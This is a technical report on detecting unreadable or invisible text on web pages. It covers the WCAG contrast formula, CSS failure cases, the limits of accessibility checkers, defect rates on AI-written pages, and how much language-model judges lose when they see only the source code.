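Most automated checks for unreadable text use a formula from the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), W3C's standard for making web pages usable by people with disabilities. The formula compares the relative luminance of the text and the background, which is their brightness on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). W3C's *MathML version of the relative luminance definition* gives the WCAG 2.2 method for calculating it. The method divides a colour's red, green and blue values, which range from 0 to 255, by 255. Each result, c, isn't proportional to the light the screen emits, so the method converts it before adding the three together.

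```
channel   = c / 12.92                      if c is at most 0.04045
          = ((c + 0.055) / 1.055) ^ 2.4    otherwise

luminance = 0.2126 × red + 0.7152 × green + 0.0722 × blue

contrast  = (lighter luminance + 0.05) / (darker luminance + 0.05)
```

Green has the largest weight because the eye is most sensitive to it, and the 0.05 allows for stray light on the screen. The ratio ranges from 1:1 for equal luminance to 21:1 for black and white.

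For the grey #999999, each channel is 153, so c is 0.6 and the converted value is about 0.3185. The three weights add up to 1, so the luminance is also 0.3185. On white, the contrast is 1.05 / 0.3685, or about 2.85:1.

W3C's *Understanding SC 1.4.3 Contrast (Minimum) (Level AA)* gives the thresholds as 4.5:1 for normal text and 3:1 for large text. Large text is at least 18 points (24 pixels), or 14 points (about 18.5 pixels) if bold. On white, the grey #999999 fails both thresholds. Testers must not round the result, so #777777 on white fails the 4.5:1 threshold at 4.48:1, while the almost indistinguishable #767676 passes at 4.54:1.

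Older display standards set a minimum contrast of 3:1 for people with normal vision. W3C multiplied this by 1.5 to get 4.5:1, which compensates for the contrast sensitivity that people typically lose when their visual acuity falls to 20/40, as is common at about age 80. Text that fails the threshold is therefore not necessarily invisible, and many people can read #999999 on white. Almost nobody can read grey text at 1.1:1.

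### Inherited colours and incomplete dark themes

In this example, someone has moved a sign-up box from the middle of a white page to its dark footer.

```html
<style>
  /* footer.css */
  .footer { background: #1a1a1a; color: #eee; }

  /* signup.css */
  .signup { background: white; }
</style>
<div class="footer">
  <div class="signup">One email a month. Unsubscribe any time.</div>
</div>
```

The box has its own background but inherits its text colour, which used to be black and is now pale grey. The contrast is about 1.16:1. W3C lists setting a background without a text colour, or the reverse, among the common failures of its contrast requirement. A reader can deduce the defect from the source, but needs both style sheets and the nesting of the HTML to do so.

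A dark theme can cause the same problem on many elements at once. Developers often store a theme's colours in CSS variables (custom properties) and switch them when the visitor's system is set to dark mode.

```css
:root  { --page: white; --text: #222; }
@media (prefers-color-scheme: dark) {
  :root { --page: #121212; --text: #eee; }
}
body   { background: var(--page); color: var(--text); }
.price { color: #222; }
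.note  { background: #fff8dc; }
```

In light mode, the price and the note both have contrast ratios above 14:1. In dark mode, the price stays almost black on an almost black page, with a ratio of about 1.2:1. The note keeps its cream background but inherits the pale text color, which reduces its ratio to about 1.1:1.

To find these faults, a reader has to check every fixed colour against both the light and dark themes. The source doesn't include the visitor's theme setting, but there are only two possibilities, so the reader can work out how the colours would look in each. A screenshot taken in light mode would show no fault.

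### Text over photographs and gradients

When the background varies, contrast depends on where each letter falls. W3C's *Text has minimum contrast*, a rule for testing pages, includes an example of dark grey text on a white-to-blue gradient in a 500-pixel box. The text starts at the white end, where its contrast is 12.6:1, and stops partway across, where the contrast is still 5:1. If the text were long enough to reach the right edge, its last letters would be on pure blue, with a contrast of about 1.5:1. The source contains the gradient's colours, but working out the contrast also requires the width of the text, which depends on the font.

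Text over a photograph is harder to check from the source code because the colours are in the image file. White text may be clear over a dark fence and disappear over a pale sky. If the photograph fills its box with `background-size: cover`, the browser crops it differently as the box changes shape, so the fence could be behind the text on a desktop and the sky behind it on a phone. To predict whether the text will be legible, a reader would need the photograph, the size of the box and the position of the text. If the photograph comes from a database, the source files alone can't show whether the defect will occur.

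However, developers can sometimes rule out the defect by reading the source. They often put a translucent black layer between white text and a photograph. A layer that is 60% opaque darkens even a pure white pixel to #666666, so the text has a contrast of at least 5.7:1 over any photograph. At 50% opacity, the minimum is about 4:1, which is enough for a large heading but not for a normal-sized caption.

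Some headings use a gradient as the colour of the letters:

```css
.hero h1 {
  background: linear-gradient(90deg, var(--brand), navy);
  background-clip: text;
  color: transparent;
}
```

A heading with gradient text has transparent letters, and the browser draws the gradient only inside their shapes. If the gradient uses `--brand` and no rule defines that variable, the gradient is invalid and the browser draws no background, so the heading is invisible. An earlier valid `background` declaration doesn't help, because the browser discards it before substituting variables. Writing `var(--brand, teal)` provides teal as a fallback.

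Moving the `background` line below `background-clip` causes a different fault. The shorthand resets the clipping, so the visitor sees a coloured rectangle without words. A reader can deduce this from the rule itself, but to detect the missing variable, they need every file that might define it, including scripts.

### Entrance animations that never start

Many pages fade in each section as the visitor reaches it.

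```css
.reveal         { opacity: 0; transition: opacity 0.6s; }
.reveal.visible { opacity: 1; }
```

A script adds the class `visible` when enough of the section is inside the window. If the script doesn't load, or stops because of an error elsewhere, the text stays at opacity 0.

The text can also stay invisible when the script works as written. Suppose the script shows a section's text only once half of the section is inside the window. A window 800 pixels high has room for two thirds of a section 1,200 pixels high, so the text can appear. On a phone, the same section might be 2,000 pixels high in a window 700 pixels high. At most 35% of it fits in the window at once, so the text never appears. To notice this from the code, a reader would have to find the one-half threshold in the script and estimate the section's height on a phone.

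Other pages use a CSS animation that starts by itself. Developers may turn off all animations for visitors who have asked their system to reduce motion:

```css
.hero h1 { opacity: 0; animation: fade-in 0.6s forwards; }
@media (prefers-reduced-motion: reduce) {
  * { animation: none !important; }
}
```

For those visitors, the heading stays at opacity 0. A reader can deduce this defect from the source, which contains both rules, and can check the page with and without reduced motion.

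Screenshots are unreliable evidence of this kind of fault. In *Rebuild Dossier*, a report on apps rebuilt by AI agents, Fawcett (2026) points out that neither a check of the DOM text nor a single screenshot captures motion. A section that is blank in a screenshot may therefore contain text that was about to appear or text that had got stuck.

How a tool takes a screenshot also affects which text appears in it. *ScreenParse* (2026), which collects screenshots of web pages, turns off animations and by default captures only the top of the page without scrolling. Turning animations off with `animation: none` can hide a heading that ordinary visitors see. If a tool captures the whole page without scrolling, sections that appear only when the visitor scrolls to them may be blank in the screenshot even though the page works.

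### Deliberately hidden and faint text

Developers sometimes hide text from sighted visitors on purpose. They add phrases such as "opens in a new window" for people who use screen readers, which are programs that read pages aloud. A class with a name like `sr-only` shrinks the phrase to a single pixel or moves it off the screen, and the name makes the intention clear to someone reading the source. Hiding text this way is a defect when sighted visitors need it too. If a developer puts the class on the only label of a phone-number field, sighted visitors see an empty box and don't know what to type.

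A collapsed menu hides its text until the visitor opens it, which becomes a defect if the button that opens it is missing or doesn't work. The text also has to be readable once it appears. W3C's contrast requirement covers text that appears when the pointer is over an element and placeholder text inside form fields.

WCAG has no contrast requirement for disabled controls. A shop may show a faint "Place order" button until the customer has filled in the address, and the faintness helps show that the button doesn't work yet. If the label is accidentally white on white, it still breaks no WCAG requirement, but the customer can't tell what the button is for.

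Text can meet the contrast threshold and still be hard to read. Browsers smooth the edges of letters by mixing the text colour with the background, so a very thin stroke may never reach its full colour. For example, #595959 on white has a contrast of 7:1, but a stroke that covers half the width of a pixel would appear at roughly 2.3:1. W3C recommends thicker fonts or stronger colours for such text, but doesn't require them. If visitors can make out the words with some effort, the text is poorly legible but not invisible.

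### What automated checkers can measure

In *Colour Contrast on the Web*, Vaughan and Ortiz Suarez (2026) checked contrast from source code alone, using archived home pages from the 500 domains that Common Crawl had captured most often. Their program paired a text colour with a background colour if the same CSS rule specified both. If a rule specified only one, the program assumed the missing colour was white for a background or black for text. It didn't read external style sheets, run scripts or resolve custom properties, and it found no colours on 188 of the 428 pages it could analyse.

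This method would pass the blue button because it would pair the white label with the blue background in one rule, and the blue link with an assumed white background in the other. Both pairs have a contrast of about 6.9:1. The visitor sees blue on blue, but no single rule contains that pair. The method can also report faults that don't exist. If one rule sets white text and another sets its dark background, the method assumes a white background and calculates a ratio of 1:1. Seven of the ten sites listed in the paper with the lowest pass rates had a worst ratio of 1.0:1, and some of those results may be false alarms of this kind. Vaughan and Ortiz Suarez acknowledge that they measured declared colours, not the rendered page.

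Most checkers therefore run in a browser and use computed styles. The computed text colour already accounts for the cascade and inheritance. The background takes more work because most elements have a transparent one, so the checker has to search the elements behind the text until it finds an opaque colour. The checker also has to account for opacity. In one of W3C's examples, black text at 30% opacity on white has a contrast of 2.1:1, but its computed colour is still black, which would give 21:1.

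W3C tells testers to take colours from the browser or the style sheets rather than read them from the screen, because smoothing changes the colours at the edges of letters. The U.S. Access Board's *8. Contrast* repeats this advice.

Computed styles alone are not enough to determine text contrast when the background is an image. Deque University's *Elements must meet minimum color contrast ratio thresholds* lists the limits of the contrast rule in version 4.9 of axe, a widely used accessibility checker. The rule does not report on text that has a background image or that another element covers. It also has difficulty with gradients, backgrounds drawn by borders or pseudo-elements, and elements outside the viewport. When axe-core, its engine, can't determine the result, it marks the element as "incomplete" for a person to review.

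In CSS, a gradient counts as a background image. On the test page *Text contrast (text-contrast)*, text over a white-to-blue gradient has a contrast ratio of 1.2:1 to 2.3:1, and neither axe nor QualWeb, another checker, detected the low contrast. In *Testing colour and contrast*, the New Zealand Government tells testers to check by hand for failures that axe and similar tools miss.

Checkers can also fail to report text that is exactly the same colour as its background. Deque University describes a contrast ratio of 1:1 as "incomplete", and W3C's test rule doesn't apply to such text because nobody can see it. Developers sometimes hide text this way on purpose, but a checker that treats it as incomplete can report a grey caption at 4.4:1 as a violation and leave a blue button with an invisible blue label for manual review, so a tester who counts only violations would miss the worse fault.

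Programs can examine pixels instead, but they need a rule for backgrounds that vary. W3C's test rule uses the highest contrast between any pixel of a letter and any background pixel around it. Text that fails this rule certainly has too little contrast, but text that passes may still be unreadable. *ColorA11Y* (2026), a tool for designers, uses the lowest contrast between the text and any background pixel within one pixel of it. If a letter in a white caption lies half over a dark forest and half over a bright cloud, it would pass W3C's rule because of the dark half, but ColorA11Y would give a warning because of the bright half.

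Another approach is to hide an element and see whether the screenshot changes. *Practice in Text, Act in Pixels* (2026) did this for 10,571 elements on 240 app screens. Hiding 10 of them changed nothing, and hiding another 79, all low-contrast text, changed the screenshot only faintly. This test would catch the blue label, which W3C's rule excludes. It would miss a caption that is readable at one end but blends into the sky at the other, because hiding that caption clearly changes the screenshot.

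### Criticisms of the formula

The WCAG formula gives the same ratio if the text and background swap colours, and it does not depend on the font. Size and boldness only determine which of the two thresholds applies, so a thin 16-pixel font and an ordinary one need the same contrast.

The best-known proposed replacement for the WCAG contrast ratio is the Accessible Perceptual Contrast Algorithm (APCA). According to *Contrast-Aware Annotation for Statistical Graphics* (2026), APCA's result depends on which colour is the text and which is the background, and it uses a different scale from the WCAG ratio. *DesignChecker* (2024), a tool for blind and low-vision web developers, combines APCA with the size, weight and purpose of the text.

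aeop, in *APCA is dead*, quotes APCA's developer, Myndex, who argues that the WCAG 2 formula dates from a time of bulky CRT screens and a few standard fonts. Myndex is promoting a competing method, so this isn't independent evidence that the older formula predicts readability badly. But the criticism about age has some basis, since W3C's rationale relies partly on an ANSI standard from 1988.

APCA is not part of any current W3C standard. Roselli (2026), in *WCAG3 Contrast as of April 2026*, explains that it was only ever an exploratory proposal for WCAG 3, the planned successor to WCAG 2, and that the working group removed it from the July 2023 draft. He doesn't know whether it will return. Myndex, in *Tuttle and Buttle*, blames "obstructionists" for setbacks to WCAG 3 and says APCA's development is continuing through a non-profit organisation.

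The group has not chosen another formula. W3C's *Text contrast sufficient (minimum)*, part of the WCAG 3 drafts, leaves the contrast measure "to be determined" but assumes it will account for text size and weight. It also tells testers to use the rendered colour of transparent text. W3C (2026) published a new working draft of WCAG 3 in September and expects several more years of work. Roselli suggests 2030 as the earliest date for a finished standard. W3C's *WCAG 3 Introduction* says WCAG 2 will remain valid for several years after WCAG 3 is finished.

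The DesignChecker paper described APCA as the contrast measure for WCAG 3 a year after APCA was removed from the draft. The tool warns about text that scores below 74.7 on APCA's scale, so its warnings are not equivalent to failures of WCAG's 4.5:1 threshold.

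## How often these defects occur

No survey seems to have counted every kind of defect that appears only after rendering on a representative sample of pages. Researchers have counted particular faults, using different denominators, such as pages, renderings of pages, or changes to a project's code. The choice of denominator can make the same set of pages seem mostly broken or mostly sound.

### AI-written pages on phones and desktops

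The most detailed count for AI-written pages comes from Guo and colleagues, who had eight AI tools write code to reproduce 60 web pages, working from a picture of each. The pages came from two existing collections, DCGen and Design2Code-Hard. Three of the tools were language models used directly (GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash), three were the same models combined with DCGen's method of splitting the picture into parts, and two were commercial coding products, v0 and Cursor.

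This produced 480 pages. The researchers discarded 226, including blank pages, malformed ones and layouts that relied on unsupported interaction, such as collapsible menus. They opened the remaining 254 in nine environments: Chrome on an Android phone, Chrome and Safari on an iPhone, and six combinations of desktop browser and operating system with a viewport of 1,280 by 800 pixels. Two annotators then compared how each page looked in Chrome on Windows, the reference, with how it looked in the other eight. The researchers analysed 203 pages in depth and kept the other 51 for testing a detection tool.

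Of the 203 pages, 139 (68%) failed in at least one environment. The rate per rendering is much lower. The detection tool's error figures imply that 99 of the 408 renderings of the 51 test pages (24%) were faulty.

The two rates differ so much because nearly all the failures were on phones. Of the 139 faulty pages, 137 failed only when the researchers compared a phone with a desktop, and the other 2 failed only when they compared desktop browsers with each other. Comparing all 203 pages in the six desktop configurations alone would have revealed only those 2.

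The study also leaves out many defects that don't depend on the environment. A blue label on a blue button looks the same in all nine environments, so comparing them with the reference reveals no difference. The 68% therefore mainly measures how often pages fail to adapt to a phone, and the share with any visible defect could be higher.

Defect rates varied widely between tools. All 43 pages that GPT-5.1 wrote directly were faulty, compared with 14 of 33 from Gemini 3 Flash, 10 of 23 from GPT-4, 11 of 14 from Cursor and 5 of 19 from v0. The samples are small and, because of the discarded pages, don't cover the same originals, so only the largest differences are meaningful. Pages that looked good in one environment could still be faulty. A language-model judge gave GPT-5.1's pages an average of 8.6 out of 15 for overall quality, the third-highest score, and v0's pages 6.9, the sixth-highest.

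The prompts didn't ask for pages that work on phones, so the results show what the tools do by default. The results may not apply to the newest models, because the researchers used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to look for faults but not to write pages.

Of the 60 human-written pages, 24 (40%) were faulty. Guo and colleagues conclude that AI-written pages fail about 1.7 times as often, but the human-written pages came from Design2Code and its harder version, Design2Code-Hard, while more than half of the AI-written ones were copies of DCGen pages. Among AI copies of Design2Code-Hard pages, 74 of 95 (78%) failed, so the gap may be wider than 1.7 times, although the human group also included pages from the easier collection. The statistical test also assumes that the 203 AI-written pages are independent, but up to eight of them copy the same original.

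### Failure types and their causes

The annotators labelled what had gone wrong in each faulty rendering. A rendering could have several labels, and a page that failed in all three phone environments counted three times.

| What the visitor sees | Share of faulty renderings |
|---|---|
| The whole page shrunk until its content is too small to read | 42.1% |
| The page at the wrong initial scale, cut off at the side or filling only part of the width | 23.1% |
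| Content that extends beyond its box or the window, or that the browser clips | 23.1% |
| A large blank gap at the bottom | 13.8% |
| A stretched image | 10.8% |
| Elements that overlap | 5.5% |
| Missing elements | 2.1% |
| Missing or altered styles | 0.5% |

Of the faulty renderings, 88.3% had at least one fault that affected the layout of the whole page, and 13.4% had a fault confined to one element, such as a stretched image. Guo and colleagues warn that the results for single elements are less certain, because a cropped picture or logo may be deliberate.

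To identify the causes, the annotators read the code of the 139 faulty pages. The paper's percentages for each cause are out of those 139 pages. Dividing by all 203 pages instead gives the share of the whole sample with each cause.

| Root cause | Pages | Share of faulty pages | Share of all pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or misused viewport tag | 64 | 46.0% | 31.5% |
| Rows that can't wrap | 41 | 29.5% | 20.2% |
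| Fixed widths or other dimensions | 27 | 19.4% | 13.3% |
| Fixed image sizes | 14 | 10.1% | 6.9% |
| Elements hidden on phones with no replacement | 3 | 2.2% | 1.5% |
| Differences between browsers | 2 | 1.4% | 1.0% |

The researchers also searched the code for signs of responsive design, such as `flex`, `grid` and Tailwind's prefixes for different window widths. They found at least one in 97.5% of "instances", a word the paper uses elsewhere for a pair of renderings. Counting pages or pairs gives the same percentage, because every page belongs to eight pairs. The figure fits 198 of the 203 pages, but it doesn't fit any whole number of the 139 faulty pages or of the full 254.

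If the figure of 198 is right, at most five pages lacked a responsive construct, so at least 134 of the 139 faulty pages had one. Finding `flex` in the source is therefore almost no evidence that a page works on a phone. A flex row may lack a wrapping rule, or a missing viewport tag may keep the rules for narrow windows from taking effect.

### Other counts for AI-written pages

Coding agents, language models that write and edit a project's files themselves, also produce low-contrast text. In *Can Vibe Coding Produce Accessible Websites* (2026), automated checkers found text below the WCAG contrast threshold on all 90 websites the agents built. The sites belonged to three projects, including a recipe planner and a travel itinerary with charts.

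The sites averaged 80.43 accessibility violations each, of which low contrast apparently accounted for 62.71, or 78%. However, a single mistake can cause many violations. In the recipe project, the same faint colours appeared in the navigation tabs, recipe cards, planner and shopping list, which suggested to the researchers that these components shared a badly chosen colour setting. Correcting that setting might remove dozens of violations.

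Few studies count these defects by type. *From Natural Language Requirements to Graphical User Interfaces* (2026) reports frequent misalignment, overlap and overflow in interface prototypes written by language models, along with list items that filled only half of their container. But the researchers examined the prototypes that scored lowest for avoiding errors, so the finding describes the worst results, not typical ones. Benchmarks with injected defects can't show how common each type is either, because researchers choose what to inject. Lei and colleagues, for example, chose which of their seven visual defect types to put into each page.

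### Low contrast on a million home pages

The data on low-contrast text come from by far the largest sample. Each year WebAIM, an accessibility organisation, runs a checker called WAVE on the home pages of the million most popular websites. WAVE examines each page after the browser has run its scripts and applied its styles.

| Year | Home pages with low-contrast text | Average instances per page |
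|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 85.3% | 36 |
| 2024 | 81.0% | 34.5 |
| 2025 | 79.1% | 29.6 |
| 2026 | 83.9% | 34 |

The first row comes from WebAIM (2019) and the next two from WebAIM's reports for 2024 and 2025. The 2026 figures come from A11y News' *Unpacking the WebAIM Million report*. The 83.9% is 4.8 percentage points higher than in 2025, though A11y News describes it as a small rise from 81% the year before, which was the 2024 figure. Cutmore (2026), in *The WebAIM Million Report 2026*, dates the latest scan to February. Total accessibility errors rose from 51 per page in 2025 to 56.1 in 2026, according to WebAIM's *tolerating inaccessibility* (2026).

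A page counts as failing in these percentages even if only one small caption is too faint. In 2025, the average home page had 1,257 elements and 29.6 instances of low-contrast text, or about one instance for every 42 elements. Many of those instances would be readable. Grey text at 4.48:1 fails the threshold for normal text, and the survey doesn't distinguish it from white text on white. The 83.9% is therefore not an estimate of how many home pages have invisible text.

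Common Crawl's *Measuring Web Accessibility from Crawl Archives* (2026) reports that about one in five sites fully met the contrast thresholds, so about 80% had a failure. This is close to WebAIM's 79.1% for 2025, but the two methods may not have found the same faults. Common Crawl used only the raw HTML of 240 sites, apparently in the same audit that Vaughan and Ortiz Suarez describe, and that method can both miss real faults and report false ones. Four in ten of the individual colour pairings it found were below the threshold.

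Home pages also differ from the rest of a website. A shop's home page may have a few carefully chosen products and no customer data, while its order page has a basket, a form, error messages and an address of any length. WebAIM reports one result per home page. A scan could miss a price that disappears only in dark mode, or a button that is unreadable only on a phone, if it didn't test those conditions.

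### Bugs found in everyday use

An older survey by the developers of Cornipickle covered pages beyond the home page. Cornipickle is a tool that checks a page against written statements about its layout, such as "all items in this menu have the same left edge". For ten months in 2014 and 2015, the developers recorded the bugs they came across in their daily use of the web. Each report contained a description, a screenshot and a saved copy of the page (Guérin, 2018, *Testing Web Applications Through Layout Constraints*).

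Hallé and Beroual report more than 90 layout bugs on 35 sites and applications, including Facebook, Dropbox, LinkedIn, Air Canada and YouTube. That is an average of more than two and a half bugs per site, but the 35 include only sites where the researchers found at least one bug, so the survey can't show what share of all sites had one.

It is more useful as a record of what could go wrong on large, professionally built sites. Overlapping elements were among the most common problems. In Moodle, a system for online courses, a table was cut off at the right, and users could not reach four more columns however wide they made the window. On Facebook, the box for typing a message suddenly disappeared. A scan of home pages would probably miss both bugs. Unless Guérin says otherwise, the bugs appeared in every browser, which is consistent with the few browser-specific failures in Guo and colleagues'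 much later sample.

### Faults that come and go

Pei and colleagues studied visual flakiness, in which the same content looks different from one run or environment to the next. They searched 31 open-source web projects for commits (saved code changes) whose descriptions or linked discussions mentioned both flakiness and something visual, such as layout or CSS. They kept 144 cases after checking the candidates by hand, and found another 118 in the Chromium browser project's bug reports, for a total of 262.

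| Source of the inconsistency | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Browsers or competing rules apply styles differently | Placeholder text doesn't line up with the cursor | 80 (30.5%) |
| An action happens before or after an element is ready | A text box sometimes isn't selected for typing | 62 (23.7%) |
| Elements are late, missing or incomplete | A pop-up message updates unreliably | 59 (22.5%) |
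| Elements move, overlap or lose their alignment | A table outgrows a narrow window | 36 (13.7%) |
| Fonts, images or style sheets load late | Text appears in a fallback font | 25 (9.5%) |

Timing problems made up 34.7% of the cases in the web projects but 10.2% of those in Chromium. Pei and colleagues suggest that Chromium coordinates its events more centrally, while web applications rely more on scripts that finish at unpredictable times.

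The study reports that visual cases made up an average of 37.2% of a project's flaky commits, but only 17.9% in the 14 projects with at least ten flaky commits. Adding up all the projects gives 144 visual cases among 1,377 flaky commits, or 10.5%. The first average is so high because every project counts equally. The CSS framework Bulma's only flaky commit was visual, so Bulma counts as 100%, while a project with 15 visual cases among 621 counts as about 2%.

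The same problem weakens the paper's conclusion that visual changes are more prone to flakiness than other changes. Averaged over all the projects, 4.6 of every thousand visual commits were flaky, compared with 1.7 of every thousand other commits. In the 14 larger samples, the rates were nearly equal, at 3.5 and 3.3. With all the commits combined, visual changes had the lower rate, at about 2.2 per thousand compared with 2.9.

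Pei and colleagues regard their prevalence figures as a lower bound, because a keyword search misses bugs that developers described in other words. Developers may also not have recorded faults that appeared once and then went away. However, some of the 262 cases came from automated test code, where a test failed intermittently but visitors may have seen nothing wrong.

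## How much judges lose when they see only the source

If visible faults affect which page people prefer, a judge that never sees the rendered page should disagree with people more often. Researchers can measure this by having a language model judge the same pages with and without the rendered result and comparing its verdicts with human ones. In the experiments below, agreement fell by anywhere from a fraction of a percentage point to more than 20 points, depending on the question and on how much evidence the researchers withheld.

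### Pairwise comparisons without the screenshot

Li and colleagues took requests from a public site where users compare web pages written by two models. Their final set has 654 pairs of pages. Annotators tried out both pages in each pair and preferred the first in 269 cases and the second in 276, with 109 ties. The language-model judges scored each page from 1 to 5 on thirteen criteria. The page with the higher total won if the totals differed by more than one point; otherwise the pair counted as a tie.

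Five models that accept images judged the pairs under three conditions. The table gives their agreement with the human verdicts.

| Judge | Code and screenshot | Code only | Screenshot only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.2% | 67.6% | 59.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 70.3% | 69.6% | 60.6% |
| GPT-4o | 67.7% | 67.4% | 59.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.8% | 64.5% | 62.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 66.4% | 64.7% | 59.6% |

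Removing the screenshot lowered agreement by 0.3 to 2.6 points, or 2 to 17 of the 654 pairs, while removing the code lowered it by 3.7 to 10.7 points. Swapping the order of the two pages changed GPT-4.1's agreement by 1.1 points, more than the 0.8 it lost without the screenshot. All five models did slightly worse without the screenshot, so the effect is probably real, but for some of them it is too small to distinguish from noise.

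A human judge reached 84.6% on the same task, about 14 points above the best model. More than half of GPT-4.1's disagreements with the annotators (104 of 194, calculated from its agreement with and without ties) were on pairs they had called ties. Much of the gap between models and people may therefore come from the models' difficulty in recognizing when two pages are equally good, and a screenshot doesn't necessarily make that easier.

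The results are less consistent when the judge scores one page at a time. Removing the screenshot raised agreement with people by 2.6 points for Claude Sonnet 4, 1.8 for GPT-4.1 and 0.9 for Qwen2.5-VL-72B, but lowered it by 1.4 points for GPT-4o and 0.2 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini and Qwen did best with the screenshot alone. Li and colleagues think that models have trouble applying a five-point scale consistently without a second page for comparison. If so, inconsistent scoring could easily outweigh any benefit from the screenshot.

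The choice of pages also limits what this experiment can show. After filtering the requests, the researchers had 2,460 pairs. They dropped 747 (30%), mostly because a page failed to deploy or came up blank. Some of those pages may have failed only because they needed an uncommon software package. But a blank page is the clearest case in which a screenshot helps, because the code may look complete, and every remaining page had passed a visual check that it displayed something.

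The screenshots showed only each page's opening view, and the pages were known to load, so the loss of 0.3 to 2.6 points measures how much one such screenshot helps a judge.

### Code readers and broken features

Li and colleagues also built WebDevJudge-Unit, a smaller test in which each task has a definite answer. It contains 502 tasks, such as clicking a "Market" tab and getting a list of cryptocurrencies. Annotators tried each task on the running page and found that 279 worked and 223 didn't. Two language models predicted the outcomes from the code, while UI-TARS-1.5, an agent that operates a browser, tried the tasks itself.

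Precision is the share of tasks a judge passed that actually worked, and recall is the share of working tasks the judge passed. The last two columns are calculated from the published percentages.

| Judge | Evidence | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | Broken tasks passed | Working tasks rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Code | 72.1% | 90.0% | 75.1% | 97 of 223 | 28 of 279 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Code | 69.6% | 93.5% | 73.7% | 114 of 223 | 18 of 279 |
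| UI-TARS-1.5 | Running page | 82.4% | 70.3% | 75.1% | 42 of 223 | 83 of 279 |

GPT-4.1, which read the code, and UI-TARS-1.5, an agent that used the page, had the same accuracy, but GPT-4.1 passed 43% of the broken tasks, more than twice the agent's 19%. The agent's accuracy was no higher because it rejected many working features, usually when it couldn't find or operate them. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't show how many more faults GPT-4.1 missed.

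Most of the test concerns function, since the most common failures were elements that did nothing (35.9%) and elements that were missing (30.9%). The 43% is therefore not a miss rate for rendering-only defects. It does show that a code reader tends to assume a feature works when its code is present and looks relevant, which would also matter for visible defects.

The researchers also combined the two kinds of judge, passing a page on checks that involved interaction if either the code reader or the agent passed it. Agreement with human preferences rose from 65.0% to 66.2% for GPT-4.1 and from 66.3% to 67.6% for DeepSeek-V3. This rule can correct a code reader that rejects a working feature, but not one that passes a broken feature, which was the code readers' more common mistake. The gain of just over one point is therefore a poor estimate of how much evidence from a browser could add.

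### Source code compared with a full browser session

*Cookie-Bench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compares source-only judging with a two-stage evaluation. The evaluator first scores a page from its source, a screenshot and its error logs. An agent then operates the page while the system records video, and the evaluator revises the scores using the recording.

The researchers removed parts of the system to measure what each contributes, then repeated the evaluation on 132 requests, twelve from each of eleven categories. Four models had each written a page for every request, giving 528 pages. People scored each page's functionality and aesthetics and gave the four pages for each request an overall ranking. The researchers converted human and machine judgements into pairwise preferences and counted a match when both favoured the same page or both judged the pair a tie.

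| Evidence | Functionality | Aesthetics | Overall preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source only | 29.5% | 52.0% | 53.8% |
| Source and one screenshot | 32.1% | 36.5% | 56.7% |
| Full system, with interaction and video | 52.9% | 54.6% | 61.6% |

Source-only judging scored 7.8 points below the full system on overall preference. Adding a single screenshot recovered 2.9 of those points, close to the largest screenshot effect Li and colleagues found. The other 4.9 points depended on using the page or watching it in use.

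Adding a screenshot helped more on pages that mainly present information, such as reports and marketing pages, than on interactive pages such as games and tools. On the informational pages, source-only judgments matched people's 50.3% of the time, compared with 57.5% with a screenshot and 63.0% for the full system. On interactive pages, the corresponding figures were 55.1%, 56.4% and 61.0%. These results are consistent with a picture mattering most when people are judging what a page displays.

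Functionality had the largest loss, at 23.4 points. Of the eleven functionality items in the human scoring guide, one covers truncated, overflowing or overlapping content, and another covers the layout at phone, tablet and desktop widths. The other nine include working controls, the correct language and the absence of runtime errors, so the loss can't be attributed to layout defects alone.

Ties complicate the comparison between 29.5% agreement and a coin toss. A judge that sees only the code may find all the requested features in two pages and give both the top score, which counts as a tie. If people preferred one page because a button on the other didn't work, that tie counts as a disagreement. The published averages don't show how often this happened.

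On aesthetics, source-only judging reached 52.0% agreement, only 2.6 points below the full system, but adding a screenshot reduced agreement to 36.5%. The drop was confined to interactive pages, where agreement fell from 52.4% to 29.6%, while on presentation pages it rose from 51.0% to 55.0%. It is hard to see why a screenshot would make a judge so much worse at assessing appearance, unless it changed how often the judge gave ties. The 52.0% is therefore weak evidence that a model can tell from the source how attractive a page is.

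Yang and colleagues report that the full system's advantage held in almost all eleven categories. For productivity tools, a judge that saw only the source agreed with people on functionality just 17.5% of the time, but on overall preference 45.0% of the time. They suggest that a judge can often rank pages correctly even when it can't verify what a tool does. The category had only twelve requests, so the exact percentages could easily change in another sample.

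Evidence from a browser session can also be wrong. In the paper's worked example, the evaluator gave a Super Mario game full marks for functionality after seeing the source and the opening screen. It later took off a point on the grounds that Mario's jump was too short to clear the first gap. But in the published log of 27 actions, the agent presses the jump key only twice, both times early on, and in the last action it is still walking towards the edge. The log contains no attempt to jump the gap, so it doesn't show that the jump is too short.

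### Single requirements checked from code, images and running pages

*FRONTALK* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tests whether pages meet specific requirements, rather than which page is better. The benchmark consists of 100 conversations in which a simulated user asks a model to build a website and then improve it over ten turns. Each request comes with written tests, such as whether every comment has a visible "Like" button. Three annotators judged 218 of these tests by hand, and the researchers compared the annotators' answers with those of three automatic evaluators.

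| Evaluator | All tests | Design tests | Functionality tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the code | 72.5% | 68.9% | 76.7% |
| Looks at an image | 70.4% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| Uses the page through a browser | 80.6% | 78.4% | 83.0% |

Guessing at random gave 50.4%. Cohen's kappa was 0.42 for the code reader, 0.39 for the image evaluator and 0.59 for the browser agent.

The code reader scored 6.3 points below the browser agent on functionality and 9.5 below it on design. It beat the image evaluator by 4.6 points on functionality but trailed it by 1.1 on design. About half of the tests seem to have concerned design, so 1.1 points is roughly one test. The code reader and the image evaluator were therefore effectively level on design, even though the code reader had no image to look at.

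Wu and colleagues describe the code reader as overly optimistic and prone to missing subtle errors. They report a false-positive rate of 19.0% for the code reader and 12.2% for the browser agent, where a false positive means passing a requirement that the page fails. They don't state the denominator, but if these are shares of all the tests, false positives made up about 69% of the code reader's mistakes and 63% of the agent's. GPT-4.1 made the same kind of error when it passed broken tasks in WebDevJudge-Unit.

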